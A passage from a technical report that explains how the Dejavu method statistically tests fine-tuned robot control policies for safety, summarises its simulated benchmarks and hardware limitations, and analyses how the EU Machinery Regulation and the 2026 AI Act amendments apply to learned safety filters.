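Later tests remain practical under the basic schedule because the number of runs they need grows only with the logarithm of 1/α_j. The level for test 100 is about 5,000 times lower than for test 1, but test 100 needs only about 3.3 times as many runs if the candidates are otherwise similar.

Dejavu also reuses the recordings of the baseline for the next candidate when one fails, and carries the error level over to the next test when one passes. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the proof only has to cover the first unsafe policy that passes. Every policy that passed before it was safe, so none used up its share of the error budget. Dejavu starts at a lower error level than the basic schedule because it reserves part of each share in case candidates fail, but the level rises towards 0.032 if they keep passing.

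The probability that at least one policy in the sequence exceeds its cost budget is then at most α plus the probability that the initial baseline was already unsafe. Tangri and Calliess set α at 7.5% and the baseline's probability of being unsafe at 2.5%, for a total of 10%. As in any CMDP, the budget limits expected cost, so a single run can exceed it.

### What the benchmarks show

Dejavu's benchmarks used no hardware. They are the three simulated tasks on which Tangri and Calliess reran SPiDR. In the running task, for example, the robot had stronger motors and a lighter body in the target environment, which stood in for the real world, than in the training simulator.

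| Task | What costs 1 per step | Cost budget | Average steps of target data | Average weight kept after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity (running) | Moving faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| PointGoal (navigation) | Entering a hazard region | 8 | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| IcyLake (crossing a 4 × 4 grid) | Stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

Dejavu kept to its lifetime safety target on all three tasks. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which trained directly in the target environment, achieved the highest reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost budget. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), an older method that also tests candidate policies on recordings, stayed safe but hardly improved on its initial policy.

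The amount of data the test needs is a serious obstacle on hardware. At 50 steps a second, a robot would have to move for 53 hours to collect 9.57 million steps. The test needs much of this data because the possible costs span a wide range. In the running task, the weighted cost of one run could in principle reach 272, while the budget is 5, so the test needs many runs to rule out rare ones with very high costs.

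Under the settings for that task, the first test would need about 430 runs of 1,000 steps, or 2.4 hours of movement at 50 steps a second, even if no run incurred any cost. A candidate with a true cost of 4 is safe, but it would need at least 2,100 runs on average to pass. Each test is limited to 1,024 runs, so it would usually reject this candidate.

Those hours are easier to obtain than the 299 clean trials above because the baseline can record them during its normal work. A warehouse robot that walks all day could collect them without additional risk, but a research robot that runs for 40 minutes a session would take too long to collect 53 hours of data.

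### Whether Dejavu's assumptions hold on a robot

The guarantee assumes that the cap on the weights never takes effect, which would make the average weight 1, but the averages in the benchmarks were lower. If the average weight were 0.80 at every step of the running task, capping could make the estimated cost too low by up to 20, four times the budget. The real error was probably smaller, because the products have had less time to grow in the early steps, which count most. The theorem still does not fully cover these runs, and the evidence that the policies were safe comes from measuring their costs afterwards.

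Another assumption is that the candidate must not learn from the current baseline's recordings, and engineers must not use the test results to choose it. Otherwise the candidate could fit chance patterns in that data. This rules out ordinary hardware fine-tuning, but a team could probably satisfy the condition by fine-tuning on some recordings and testing on others. HCPI already does this, using a fifth of the data for training and the rest for the test.

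Dejavu also requires that runs be independent and start from the same range of states, and that the physics stay constant. On a real robot, the physics changes within a single session as motors heat up and batteries drain. Tangri and Calliess leave changing dynamics and operation without resets to future work.

Finally, the baseline must sometimes take the actions that the candidate would take. If the robot always executes the mean of its policy's action distribution, as in Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning method, there are no usable ratios for other actions. The baseline would have to keep some randomness in its commands while in service, which could make a walking robot less stable.

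An unchanged fallback causes less difficulty. If hand-set tilt limits determine when it takes over, the robot acts the same way under either policy while the fallback is in control, so the ratio is 1 and the product does not grow. The test would then apply only to the candidate together with its fallback.

### Rules for machines that change after assessment

A company that sells a robot must also meet safety rules, which usually involve an assessment before the robot enters service. Nguyen and colleagues argue that robot-safety standards assume fixed behaviour and offer no clear way to recertify a robot that keeps learning. They don't name a particular standard, so their criticism does not establish how ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots revised in 2025, applies to policy updates.

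One survey proposes requiring approval for each update. A small update would first be tested in a simulator or a learned model of the robot. Further checks would determine whether protected safety skills have become worse and whether the robot's goals still match what its operators want. People could still pause learning and restore an earlier version. The survey also recommends recording every change, and notes that changes are easier to audit when they are kept outside the main network, as low-rank corrections are.

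The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023).

The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess, two of which concern machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The other covers machinery with such systems built in.

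Article 3 defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A safety component can be software. The article does not define "self-evolving", and Cristal Standards (2025) reports considerable debate among AI practitioners and lawyers about its meaning.

Article 3 also defines a "substantial modification" of a machine already in use. It is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also call for either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

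Fine-tuning that the manufacturer planned therefore falls outside this definition, even if it changes the robot's gait considerably. Retraining by an owner might meet the definition if it teaches the robot to carry loads that make it topple and the robot then needs additional protection against falling. The definition depends on an update's physical consequences and does not limit how many weights may change.

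The regulation does not apply to machinery specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A custom-built prototype robot may qualify for this exemption, but it is less clear that a mass-produced quadruped does just because a university bought it.

The European Union's AI Act also changed in 2026. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and entered into force three days later. Before this change, AI safety components in machinery could fall under both the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and the Machinery Regulation.

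Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules adopted under an existing law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says the aim is to reorganize the obligations, not remove them, and that the practical effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. Until those acts are adopted, manufacturers may rely on standards developed for the AI Act that cover the relevant requirements.

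Before the final adoption of the 2026 changes, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised that manufacturers' risk assessments must follow current technical standards until harmonized standards under the Machinery Regulation appear. To avoid liability, manufacturers must also take account of the state of science and technology.

### Hand-set and learned filters under the Machinery Regulation

The wording of the two machine-learning categories suggests that the regulation treats a hand-set filter differently from a learned one. The extent of the difference depends on what "self-evolving" means. The narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning in use, while the broad reading covers any behaviour that comes from training, even if the weights no longer change. The table applies both readings to common designs, assuming that the filter and fallback perform a safety function. These classifications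 are based on the wording and are not official rulings.

| Filter and fallback | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set tilt limits, conventional fallback controller | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hand-set tilt limits, fallback network with frozen weights | Not covered | Covered |
| Learned risk critic with frozen weights | Not covered | Covered |
| Risk critic or fallback that keeps learning on the robot | Covered | Covered |

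A design may therefore fall into these categories even if its limits are set by hand, because the fallback also helps protect people. The learning policy itself seems to fall outside them as long as a separate filter and fallback keep people safe. If engineers remove the filter because the policy has learned to avoid unsafe actions, the policy may then perform the safety function and come under the stricter rules.

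Whether the filter counts as a safety function also depends on what it protects, because the regulation mainly addresses people's health and safety. A tilt limit that only prevents damage to a small robot's motors may not count, whereas one that stops a 50 kg robot from falling on someone plausibly would.
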